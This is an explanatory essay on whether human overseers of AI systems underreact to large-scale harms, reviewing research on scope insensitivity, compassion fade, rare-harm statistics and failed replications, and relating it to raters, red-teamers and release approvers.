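# Do human overseers underreact to large-scale harms from AI?

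## What overseers judge, and what counts as underreacting

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of people to catch or stop harm from AI systems. Developers ask some people to score what their models write and others to provoke the models into misbehaving, and senior staff decide whether to release a model. The largest services handle so many conversations that a fault most users never encounter can still hurt thousands of people in a week. Overseers therefore have to take into account how many people are harmed, and psychologists have gathered evidence since at least the 1990s that people do this badly. In many experiments, concern for victims grows more slowly than their number, and in some it shrinks as the number rises. Other experiments suggest that people who search for rare things tend to overlook them. Few of these experiments involved people who oversee AI systems,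 so whether overseers underreact to large-scale harm remains largely open.

### Raters, red-teamers and approvers

An overseer is anyone whose judgment should catch or stop harm from an AI system. The word covers jobs that have little in common.

Raters score AI outputs or performance for quality or harm. They typically see one answer, or two side by side, and give a score or pick the better one. Raters usually aren't told how many other users will get a similar answer.

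A red-teamer tries to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find the fault. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic wants its internal team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty programs combined. Because red-teamers provoke the failures they see, a successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little information about how often ordinary users run into it.

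An approver decides whether to allow a model's release or a single action by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer). Someone supervising an agent sees a proposed command and a request for permission, while someone approving a release sees a summary of other people's work. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a report on the ways a model could cause catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve the report.

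At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising this framework. A release approver at either company could do the whole job without reading a harmful conversation, though such conversations may be nearly all that a rater reads.

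### A harm too rare to find by reading

Expected harm is the probability of harm per use, times the number of uses, times the severity of each harm. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a week, and in 1 of every 100,000 the model gives a dangerously wrong answer about a drug dose. The prevalence of the harm, or the share of conversations in which it occurs, is 0.001%, which comes to about 10,000 harms a week.

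A panel of raters that reads 5,000 conversations drawn at random cannot get close to the true number of harms by counting. Each conversation has a 0.99999 chance of being clean, so about 95% of such panels (0.99999 to the power 5,000) would find no harm at all. Nearly all the others would find exactly one case. If they took 1 in 5,000 as the true rate, they would estimate 200,000 harms a week, which is twenty times too many.

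If a panel finds no harms in n conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations, and gave it for samples larger than 30. For a panel that reads 5,000 conversations, the upper limit is 3 in 5,000, or 600,000 harms a week at a billion conversations a week. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the panel would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no harms.

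*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states the rule for independent trials, and fifty conversations from the same user are not independent. The rule also works only if readers recognise the harms they see, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, pairs it with the question of how thorough the search for harm was. Raters who miss half of the dangerous answers they read have in effect read half as many conversations, and their upper limit doubles to 1.2 million harms a week. The limit is also not a best guess. In the example it is sixty times the true figure, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

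Developers can learn more from a small sample than how many failures it contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the same mismatch between test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models that answer billions a day. They estimate how probable a bad answer is for each query, even when the model happens to answer safely, and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger volumes. Using 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. The method requires a statistical model and either the AI system's output probabilities or many repeated answers, none of which are available to a rater who has only a stack of transcripts.

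### Four steps from harm to response

An overseer has to notice a harm, estimate how often it occurs, judge how much its size matters, and act. A reaction can fall short at any step, and fixing one step may not improve the others.

Overseers can fail to notice a harmful case that is in front of them. The best-known example is the low-prevalence effect, in which observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Overseers can also notice everything in front of them and still estimate the risk wrongly. The panel that reads 5,000 clean conversations has overlooked nothing, but it is wrong to conclude from them that the service is safe. Experts who forecast an AI catastrophe can only estimate, since they have no past cases to count.

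Valuing fails when people know the number of victims but respond too little to it. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) describes the possible responses as simple functions. If X is the response to one victim and N is the number of victims, a proportional response is R = X × N. Psychophysical numbing, a term from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997), means that each additional life at risk adds less concern than the one before, though total concern still rises. Dickert and colleagues write this as R = X × N^b, with b between 0 and 1. If b is 0.5, 10,000 victims evoke 100 times the response to one, so each counts for a hundredth of what a lone victim would. Compassion fade means that total concern or help falls as the number of victims rises, so b is negative. If b is −0.5, 10,000 victims get a hundredth of the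 response that one person would get alone. Scope neglect, or scope insensitivity, is the broader term for a valuation that changes little or not at all when the quantity changes greatly, as when people offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. In that case, b is close to zero.

In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) compares numbing to the way the eye and ear lose sensitivity as light and sound grow stronger. He says people will hardly feel the difference between 87 and 88 lives if they see the two numbers separately. This is separate evaluation, in which people judge one case alone. In joint evaluation, they judge several cases side by side, and a number that means little by itself may mean a good deal next to another.

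The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to help a specific known person more than unnamed or statistical victims. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, introduce it cautiously, as something many people believe. Probability neglect is reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. It can cause too much alarm as easily as too little.

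Finally, people may correctly judge how bad a harm is and still do nothing. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisory group when the group judges a risk unacceptable. Slovic finds something similar in governments that vowed never again to permit genocide but repeatedly put security concerns ahead of intervening. He attributes this partly to numbness and partly to a narrow focus on tangible downsides.

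Experiments usually isolate one or two of these steps. A visual search task measures noticing, a survey of forecasters measures estimating, and a donation study measures valuing and, to a small extent, acting. Visual search tasks don't measure how much people care about harm, so a rater who misses a rare dangerous answer may still care a great deal about its 10,000 victims.

### Underreacting compared with what

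Judging that someone underreacts requires a standard for how strongly they should react. Research on numbing usually uses proportionality to the number of people harmed. Dickert and colleagues base this standard on the principle that all lives have equal value, so the ten-thousandth victim should add as much to the response as the first. They allow one exception, which Slovic also describes. When losses threaten the survival of a whole group, each further life should count for more than the last. By either standard, a response that levels off as the number of victims grows is an underreaction.

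However, proportional concern need not lead to proportional effort. The formula assumes that each additional life costs the same to save, as with vaccine doses or bowls of rice. This is often untrue of software, because one correction to a model protects every user at once. A company that makes the same repair for 1,000 harms as for 10,000 may therefore be consistent. The most it would spend on the repair should grow with the number of harms, but an experiment that records only whether people act doesn't measure that amount.

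A response can also level off because budgets are limited. A safety team with forty hours a week cannot spend ten times as long on a problem ten times the size. A fixed budget limits the team's total hours, but the team still chooses how to divide them. If it spends all forty on the smaller of two equally serious and equally fixable problems, the limited budget does not justify that choice.

False alarms are a better excuse. An automated monitor that caught all 10,000 dangerous conversations in the example but wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones would produce some ten million false flags a week, about a thousand for every real one. At a minute per flag, reviewing them would take more than 4,000 full-time staff. Monitoring also takes computing power, and Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%. For a single action, refusing makes sense when the probability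 of harm exceeds C/(C + H), where H is how bad the harm would be and C is how bad a needless refusal would be. If the harm is a thousand times as bad as a needless refusal, an approver should refuse when the chance of harm is above roughly 1 in 1,000 and approve otherwise. Approving nearly everything can therefore be the right policy. The same trade-off applies to releases, where Anthropic has its approvers weigh a model's remaining risk against its benefits.

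Some philosophers object to adding up harms across people. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, argued that suffering does not sum in this way, since many mild headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine." On his view, a rescuer who can save either one person or fifty may as well toss a coin, which gives everyone the same chance. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle position, on which a person's claim to help counts toward the total only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Enough people facing life confined to bed can then outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing very minor harms can. An overseer who ignores a small annoyance to a hundred million users in order to prevent one death might therefore be underreacting by the standard of expected harm, but not by Voorhoeve's.

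The middle position is harder to apply when AI exposes very many people to a tiny risk each, as it often does. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a choice between saving a hundred Texans from certain death and removing a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Removing that risk saves 800 lives in expectation. The most popular versions of the middle position still favour the Texans, either because each New Yorker's risk is so small or because probably no New Yorker will die. Francis rejects both versions. Discounting each person's claim by their own small risk would also mean saving one named man over 800 people whom a lottery is about to pick from the eight million, which Francis finds absurd. The drug-dose example resembles the lottery, because no single conversation carries more than a 1-in-100,000 risk, yet thousands of harms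 a week are practically certain. If Francis is right, overseers should not dismiss such harms because each user's risk is small.

So the charge of underreaction is stronger against some patterns than others. When harms are equally serious and take the same resources to prevent, nearly every view less extreme than Taurek's gives more weight to larger numbers. Zhang (2024) argues in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation* that even theories that require a choice to be justified to each person individually can do this. Compassion fade and a completely flat valuation violate that modest requirement, whereas psychophysical numbing violates only strict proportionality, which is easier to dispute.

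The standard that is hardest to dispute is one that overseers or their employers have already adopted. Dickert and colleagues count insensitivity to numbers as a policy failure when the goal is to help as many people as possible and the decisions do not match that goal. Debiasing, meaning any training, presentation or procedure intended to bring judgments closer to a stated standard, also requires someone to state the standard first. Developers have stated theirs only loosely. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with dangerous enough capabilities, but the approvers must judge how much is sufficient.

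## Birds in oil ponds: whether stated value follows the number at stake

The finding that people offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 comes from a survey that Exxon paid for. In March 1989 the company's tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The same year, a US appeals court ruled that claims for environmental damage could include nonuse value if it could be measured reliably. Nonuse value is what a clean coast or a living bird is worth to people who will never see it. No market sets a price for it, so economists estimate it by contingent valuation, which means describing a programme in a survey and asking people how much they would pay for it.

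Exxon expected the government to use this method against it and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the method. They published their results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Two of the economists wrote about the work in a 2010 reissue. Kevin Boyle wrote that the team chose its lines of research without pressure or guidance from Exxon. William Desvousges thanked his contacts at Exxon for their guidance on all aspects of the research, and recalled that he had expected the bird survey to pass its test.

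### What the shoppers answered

Researchers surveyed 1,205 adults, excluding full-time students, at two shopping malls in and around Atlanta in May and June 1991. In a booklet that took about ten minutes to fill in, shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were landing in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States and dying. They also read that a federal rule could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass the cost on to customers. The researchers then asked for the most that each household would agree to pay per year, in higher prices, to prevent a given number of these deaths each year. The number was about 2,000 for one group, 20,000 for a second and 200,000 for a third.

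Desvousges and colleagues excluded 350 booklets, mostly because the shopper gave no figure or seemed to be protesting the question. In the rest, the mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. On average, the first group offered 4 cents a bird and the third less than a twentieth of a cent. These means give a b of about 0.02 in the formula R = X × N^b, where b is 1 for a proportional response.

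The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. The researchers estimated that the samples would have had to at least double for the differences to become significant, so the survey can't show whether stated value stayed flat or rose slightly with the number of birds. The results do rule out anything near a proportional rise. Tight household budgets don't explain its absence, because if 200,000 birds are worth $88, a proportional value for 2,000 birds would be 88 cents, which any household could afford.

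A companion survey on oil spills had an even stranger result. Shoppers offered a mean of $144 a year for response centres that would deal with only small spills, while a separate group offered $95 for centres that would deal with both small and large spills. That result is much less well known than the bird survey, which caught the attention of a panel of experts that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had convened to judge this survey method. In 1993 the panel recommended that such surveys include a scope test, which checks whether people offer more when the quantity at stake is larger.

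### One bird and its feathers

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) propose that a hundred times as many deaths make so little difference because people don't value the set of victims at all. Instead, people picture a typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird that cannot get out of the oil, and look for a dollar amount that seems to match the strength of the feeling it produces. The number of birds doesn't affect any of these steps unless something draws attention to it.

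On this view, a dollar answer expresses an attitude, much as a rating does. Kahneman and colleagues support this with a study of 37 public issues, most of them environmental, in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum each answered one kind of question. Some stated what they would pay, and others rated the issue's importance, their political support for a proposed remedy, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Payments ranked the issues in a similar order to each of the ratings, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. The answers therefore probably share a source, but the study doesn't show that the source is a mental picture, and the oil-soaked bird is a guess about what people reading the survey imagined.

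The account also allows numbers to matter when they are prominent and easy to judge as high or low. Even then, people seem to add the number to their feeling when they should multiply the two. In an unpublished experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people judged population declines of different sizes in different species. A steeper decline raised concern by about the same amount for a well-loved species as for an obscure one, whether people answered in dollars or on a rating scale. If people had multiplied, it would have raised concern more for the well-loved species.

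Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, draw a related distinction between valuing by feeling and valuing by calculation. They argue that people who go by feeling react to whether something is present and hardly to how much of it there is, so the value they give it jumps between none and some but barely rises after that. People who calculate respond more steadily to quantity. In one of their experiments, the monetary value of a reward made less difference to people when the reward was music books, which carry some feeling, than when it was cash. This contrast accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers (90% confidence interval, 0.3% to 5%).

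Feldman and Tam (2021), in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but the effect was about half as large, explaining 1% of the variation in answers (0.3% to 3%). FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect is probably real, at least for music books. But answers to such questions vary for many reasons, so a share of 1% or 2% doesn't show how much stated value rose with the number of books. It is also weak evidence for a general law about feeling, let alone one about victims.

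### The case for better surveys

The most thorough reply came from the economist Richard Carson, who also had a stake in the dispute. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, report the large national survey they ran to value preventing another spill like that of the *Exxon Valdez*. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, grants that a survey can produce answers that do not rise with the quantity. The disagreement is over whether careful design usually prevents this. Two prominent critics, Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, had written that they knew of no quantitative tests other than those by Exxon's researchers and Kahneman. Carson counted more than thirty tests that had shown different quantities to separate samples, and in many of them people offered more money for larger quantities.

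Some of the best evidence that stated value rises with scale came from Exxon's own researchers. In one of their surveys, people offered an average of $28.54 to protect a single wilderness area, and a separate group offered $78.90 to protect all 57 areas in the region. The single area was among the largest, with about a tenth of the total acreage, so a tenfold increase in land nearly tripled the payment. This gives an exponent b of about 0.44, well below the 1 that would be proportional but far above the result of the bird survey.

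Carson also found that a few very large answers obscured a trend in the bird data. Two psychologists working for Exxon had given the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, and the group means were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest answers in the whole experiment, the means become $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. In the original survey, trimming the extreme answers leaves a significant link between the payment and the percentage of birds saved, although the trimmed means still don't rise at every step. Carson concludes that the study should probably still count as a case of insensitivity for anyone willing to accept evidence from a quick survey in a shopping mall.

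The shoppers may also have cared mainly about the survival of the population rather than individual birds. Next to each number, the booklet gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". A shopper with that concern who went by the percentages would see three minor losses and might reasonably give three similar answers. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, cite a meta-analysis by Ojea and Loureiro that fits this explanation. It found that payments followed quantity more closely when researchers described the change in absolute numbers.

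Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking what the programme would cost. Many people in early discussion groups did this, when the researchers wanted to know what a programme was worth to them. The researchers therefore stated in bold type in the final booklet that the worth was what mattered. Anyone who still thought about cost had no reason to offer more for 200,000 birds, because netting the same ponds costs the same however many birds it saves.

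Carson and Kahneman also disagree about which kind of test should count. In an external test, different people see different quantities, as in the malls. In an internal test, the same person values several quantities, and answers usually rise with the amount. Kahneman suspected that internal tests had kept economists from noticing the problem, since someone who has just offered $20 for one lake will feel foolish offering $20 for ten. Carson thinks internal tests are more informative than Kahneman does. Boyle, looking back in 2010, argued that external tests are stricter than ordinary life, since shoppers in a real market can compare the alternatives side by side.

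Both points seem right, because external tests measure separate evaluation and internal tests measure joint evaluation. An approver reading a report on a single incident evaluates it separately, while a safety team ranking a month of incidents evaluates them jointly.

### How much response is enough

A survey passes a scope test if people offer significantly more for the larger quantity, and with a big enough sample even a very small difference is significant. Kahneman and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Carson and Robert Mitchell on the risk from chlorinated drinking water, in which a 600-fold increase in yearly deaths raised the average payment from $3.78 to $15.23. The payment rose about fourfold, so the amount per death prevented fell by a factor of about 150. Kahneman and colleagues also dispute one of the large surveys on Carson's side, in which people offered more to help two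 species of fish and two of birds than to help the fish alone. The birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so people may simply have been paying for the eagle.

Carson answers that economic theory predicts only the direction of the change. Diamond had proposed a stricter test, in which the payment for two things together should equal the payment for the first plus what someone who already has the first would pay for the second. Carson objects that applying this test requires strong further assumptions about people's preferences. Consumers can also have enough of something. Lopes and Kipperberg mention a study of land for giant pandas in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. Kahneman and colleagues find this kind of explanation hard to believe for pollution, where it would mean that cleaning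 a few of Ontario's lakes satisfies most of the public's demand for clean lakes.

In 1994 the government's panel clarified its position, warning against relying on statistical significance and saying that a survey fails if its results are "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the damage. Economists have since tried to quantify plausibility with the scope elasticity, the percentage change in payment for each 1% change in quantity. If payments follow the formula R = X × N^b, the elasticity is b. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, some researchers accept any elasticity reliably above zero, while others have suggested minimums of 0.2 or 0.5.

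Lopes and Kipperberg reviewed thirteen explanations for why stated values barely rise with the size of a harm, then tested several of them in a survey of 1,400 Norwegians. Each person read about an oil spill of one of four sizes near the Lofoten islands. The estimated payment rose from 1,086 kroner a year to prevent the smallest spill to 1,869 to prevent the largest, an elasticity of 0.27. Only the difference between the smallest and largest spills was statistically significant. After adjusting for how likely each person thought the spill was, the elasticity rose to 0.41. So some of the apparent indifference to size came from people who doubted that the larger disaster would happen, and that doubt calls for a different remedy than a lack of concern would.

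The 0.27 should be read with some caution, because its formula tends to give high values when the two quantities are far apart. The formula divides the change in payment by the change in quantity, each taken relative to the average of its two values. The change in quantity can therefore never count as more than twice the average, however large the second quantity is. The drinking-water answers score 0.60 by this formula, which is above even the stricter minimum, though the b that links them is only 0.22. The two payments themselves are a better guide to whether people respond adequately to a 600-fold difference.

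The wider dispute over contingent valuation never ended. The OECD notes that thousands of studies have used the method and that Hausman was still calling it "hopeless" in 2012.

### From shoppers to overseers

None of the survey respondents oversaw an AI system, and most of the dispute about the surveys concerns things overseers don't do, such as spending household money or guessing what netting costs. A household may reasonably stop paying once it has as much bird protection as it wants, but an overseer acts for other people, and each further victim is hurt as badly as the first. It would therefore be a mistake for an overseer's priorities to level off in the same way as the number of victims grows.

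People's weak response to a large number seen on its own may well carry over to AI oversight. Like the shoppers' booklet, a report that a fault has affected 200,000 users gives its reader little basis for judging the number. Some economists expect people who know a good well to respond more to its quantity, so experience might help. In the Norwegian survey, though, controlling for whether people had seen damage from an oil spill left the elasticity practically unchanged, at 0.28. Replacing dollars with a rating scale wouldn't obviously help either, because the two agreed closely in Kahneman's studies.

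Of the people studied in this literature, mock jurors come closest to those who judge harm for a living. Kahneman, Schkade and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had 899 jury-eligible adults read about companies whose products had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, others rated how severely it should be punished, and others set the damages in dollars. The three measures ranked the cases similarly. But when the researchers varied how badly the victim was hurt, the punishment ratings and dollar awards changed with the severity of the injury, while the outrage ratings stayed the same.

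It was reasonable for the outrage ratings to ignore the severity of the injury, since behaviour can be equally reckless whether it does a little damage or a lot. A rater who scores how bad a model's answer is may likewise ignore how many people will receive it and still answer the question correctly. The jurors' cases varied the severity of an injury, not the number of victims, so they cannot show how raters would respond to scale. They do show that the choice of question matters, because people who judged the conduct ignored the severity of the injury, while different people who decided what should be done about the conduct took it into account.

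## Lives at risk: the evidence for emotional numbing and the failed replications

The mock jurors judged injuries of different severity. Other experiments keep the harm the same and vary how many people face it, to test whether concern grows in proportion to the number of lives at risk. The results have been used to support three claims that are easy to confuse: psychophysical numbing, compassion fade and the identifiable victim effect. These claims make different predictions, and some have held up much better than others in large replications. The participants were students, online volunteers and donors, and none of them oversaw an AI system.

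### A bend, a fall and a gap

In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, Slovic (2006) graphed several ways the value placed on saving lives might change with the number of lives at risk. A proportional response gives a straight line. Under psychophysical numbing, the curve flattens but never falls. Under compassion fade, it peaks at one victim, starts to fall at the second and collapses at some larger number. Slovic suggested that this decline partly explains why the world ignores genocides such as Rwanda's, in which 800,000 people died in about 100 days. The experiments behind the falling curve had compared one child with two or eight, so he was extrapolating far beyond the data.

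The identifiable victim effect has no such curve, because it predicts only that people help identified victims more than unidentified ones, whatever their number. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* distinguishes this from the singularity effect, in which people help one victim more than a group. Some well-known experiments varied identifiability and number at once. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic compared donations to a named girl in Mali with donations to millions of hungry Africans. The larger donations to the girl could have come from her name, her story or her being a single victim.

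### The same lives in two camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested numbing indirectly, by holding constant the number of lives a programme would save and varying the number at risk. In their first study, 54 students imagined being an official in a small developing country and compared programmes of about equal cost. Two of these would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The alternatives were to repair roads or reduce unemployment at home. Students saw the programmes in pairs, never with both camps in the same pair. On a scale from 6 (strongly for the refugee programme) to −6 (strongly against), support averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one.

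A curve that flattens as the numbers grow predicts this. Suppose the felt size of a tragedy grows with the square root of the number of people in danger. Reducing that number from 11,000 to 6,500 would lower the feeling by about 24 units, while reducing it from 250,000 to 245,500 would lower it by less than 5. Saving the same 4,500 lives would therefore seem more than five times as valuable in the smaller camp.

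In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, their ratings averaged 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. In half of the scenarios, the plane had a 60% chance of working, which cuts the expected number of lives saved by 40%. This lowered the average rating by a third of a point, while a larger camp lowered it by almost two points even though the number of lives saved was the same.

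The students rated large camps lower by just as much when 93% of the need for water was already met as when only 5% was. This suggests that they weren't avoiding large camps for practical reasons, such as the risk that a little water might start a riot in a desperate crowd or that survivors might catch the disease again. Those risks should have worried them far more when only 5% of the need was met.

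In the third study, 165 students stated how many lives a medical treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The same students then compared three treatments side by side, seeing how many lives each would save, and more than 60% ranked them by that number.

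These results can be explained without emotional numbing. The 4,500 refugees are 41% of the small camp and under 2% of the large one, so people who go by percentages would prefer to help the small camp even if they cared equally about everyone in both. Slovic found direct evidence of this habit when he asked separate groups of students about an airport-safety measure. Students supported it more strongly when told it would save 98% of 150 lives than when told it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of 150 lives got more support than saving 150. A percentage has an obvious maximum, so 98% is clearly good, whereas 150 lives, like 200,000 birds, is hard to judge without something to compare it with.

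Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane study replicated in both samples. Camp size accounted for 62% and 24% of the variation in answers after setting aside the other factors, compared with 55% in the original. The study with paired programmes gave the opposite result in all three attempts, with people preferring to save lives in the larger camp. The reversed effects accounted for between 6% and 21% of the variation, compared with 14% for the original effect.

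Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how people compared the programmes and how strongly they prioritised their own country. A camp of 250,000 plausibly makes the refugee crisis look like the greater emergency when people compare a plane with a plan to mend roads. Someone who rates the plane on its own may think instead about how little of the camp's need it would meet. Whatever the cause, a larger number at risk can raise or lower the value people put on the same rescue, depending on how the question is asked.

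### One child against eight

The best-known evidence for compassion fade comes from the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov. As Slovic describes their work, they asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, so the same donation helped eight times as many children when it went to the group. Yet people gave far more to individual children than to the group. Kogut and Ritov also found that showing donors names and photographs raised contributions mainly when there was a single child.

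In 2019 another team repeated that experiment with Americans and analysed the answers of 1,835 of them. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would donate. The team found no reliable difference between donations for one child and for eight, and names and photographs made no reliable difference in either case. Donations clearly dropped only when the researchers described the children as Russian. The $5 limit could have hidden some differences, since the average donation was about $3 and many people offered the full amount. But the limit did not restrict participants' ratings of their distress and sympathy, which were also no higher for one child than for eight.

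This is poor evidence for compassion fade, but it doesn't show that people respond well to numbers. Eight children in danger ought to matter more than one, but participants offered about the same amount to help eight as to help one.

The evidence that compassion begins to fade at the second victim may also have another explanation. In an early experiment that Slovic describes, Swedish students could donate to Rokia, to a boy named Moussa, or to a fund that would help one of the two. They gave least to the fund. But the money would still have reached only one child, and people dislike not knowing what they are paying for. Slovic cites a study in which people offered an average of $22 for a $50 gift certificate, but only $16 for a lottery that would give them either a $50 certificate or a $100 one. The Swedish students may have given less because they disliked the uncertainty, not because they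 felt less for two children than for one. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues later reported more experiments in *Compassion Fade* (2014) and concluded that compassion "may begin" to decline with the second life in danger. They also reversed the decline by describing several children as more of a unit, so it seems to depend on how people picture the victims as well as on how many there are.

*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest support for a fall in helping. It pooled 95 samples with a total of 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims received less help, both in what people said they would do and in what they did. Group size had no significant effect on empathic concern. Larger groups instead reduced how good people expected to feel about helping and how much difference they thought their help would make. If help does fade, "compassion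 fade" may be the wrong name for it. Neither of these motives applies easily to AI oversight, because a safety team doesn't choose its work for the warm feeling and one fix can protect a million users.

Data from real appeals fit neither curve well. ERNOP (2025), a European network of philanthropy researchers, summarised a study of the crowdfunding site GoFundMe in which giving rose with the number of beneficiaries up to six and then declined. Each extra person brought in only about $25 more in total. Many donors on such sites are friends of the people in need, and a family of seven may differ from a single patient in other ways, so the peak at six may have nothing to do with compassion.

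The identifiable victim effect has fared worst. A 2016 meta-analysis put the average effect at a correlation of 0.05, which would explain a quarter of 1% of the variation in helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same studies, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and corrected the estimate to 0.002. They also tried to replicate the experiment on the girl in Mali. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, that experiment's entry in the online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with an effect of 0.000. Feldman also worked on the refugee-camp replications, so these results don't come from wholly independent laboratories.

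### Unable to feel, or unwilling

Psychologists have proposed two main reasons why people might feel less for many victims than for one. The older explanation is that people's attention and feeling are limited, so a group, which is less concrete and harder to picture than a single person, never triggers much emotion. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argued instead that people expect a group's needs to be overwhelming or expensive and dampen their feelings in advance. An overseer with limited feelings would need help from numbers and rules, whereas one who dampens them to avoid a personal expense might feel more when someone else pays for the remedy.

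In three experiments, Cameron and Payne showed students photographs of children from Darfur. In the first, half of the 120 students expected to be asked later how much they would donate. These students felt slightly less compassion for eight children than for one, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.28). The other half felt more compassion for eight. In the second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Only those who described themselves as good at controlling their emotions were less upset about larger groups.

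The third experiment tested damping directly by telling some students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel. Those told to stay detached were less upset about eight children than about one, while the number made no significant difference to how upset the others were. This fits the theory, but the theory also implies that among students who saw eight children, those told to stay detached should have been clearly less upset than the others. That difference was not significant (p = 0.32).

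Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment with 1,177 Americans and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned about a donation question. The warning was a weak manipulation, since nearly 59% of those who did not receive it still expected a request for money. The team therefore also compared participants by whether they expected a request. Those who did reported more compassion, but if they had been damping their emotions, they should have reported less.

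This result is evidence against both explanations. A limit on feeling was supposed to explain why eight children evoke less compassion than one, but in this study they evoked more. Slovic, the leading proponent of that idea, was one of the researchers, so a bias against compassion fade probably doesn't explain the result.

### Lives and lottery entries in a brain scanner

A recent study appears to support the limit again. For *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) scanned the brains of 25 young adults in Britain as they read 200 short headlines about real people in danger. The headlines described between one person and tens of thousands, in Britain or one of 56 other countries. Participants also read 100 notices, mixed in with the headlines, that they might lose credits, which were entries in a lottery for two £50 prizes.

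When more credits were at risk, activity rose in visual areas and in part of the prefrontal cortex. When more British lives were at risk, activity did not rise in any region and fell in many. For lives abroad, activity in most of the responsive regions was low for one person, higher for groups of up to 500, and low again for larger groups. The researchers tested for this pattern only after noticing it in their data.

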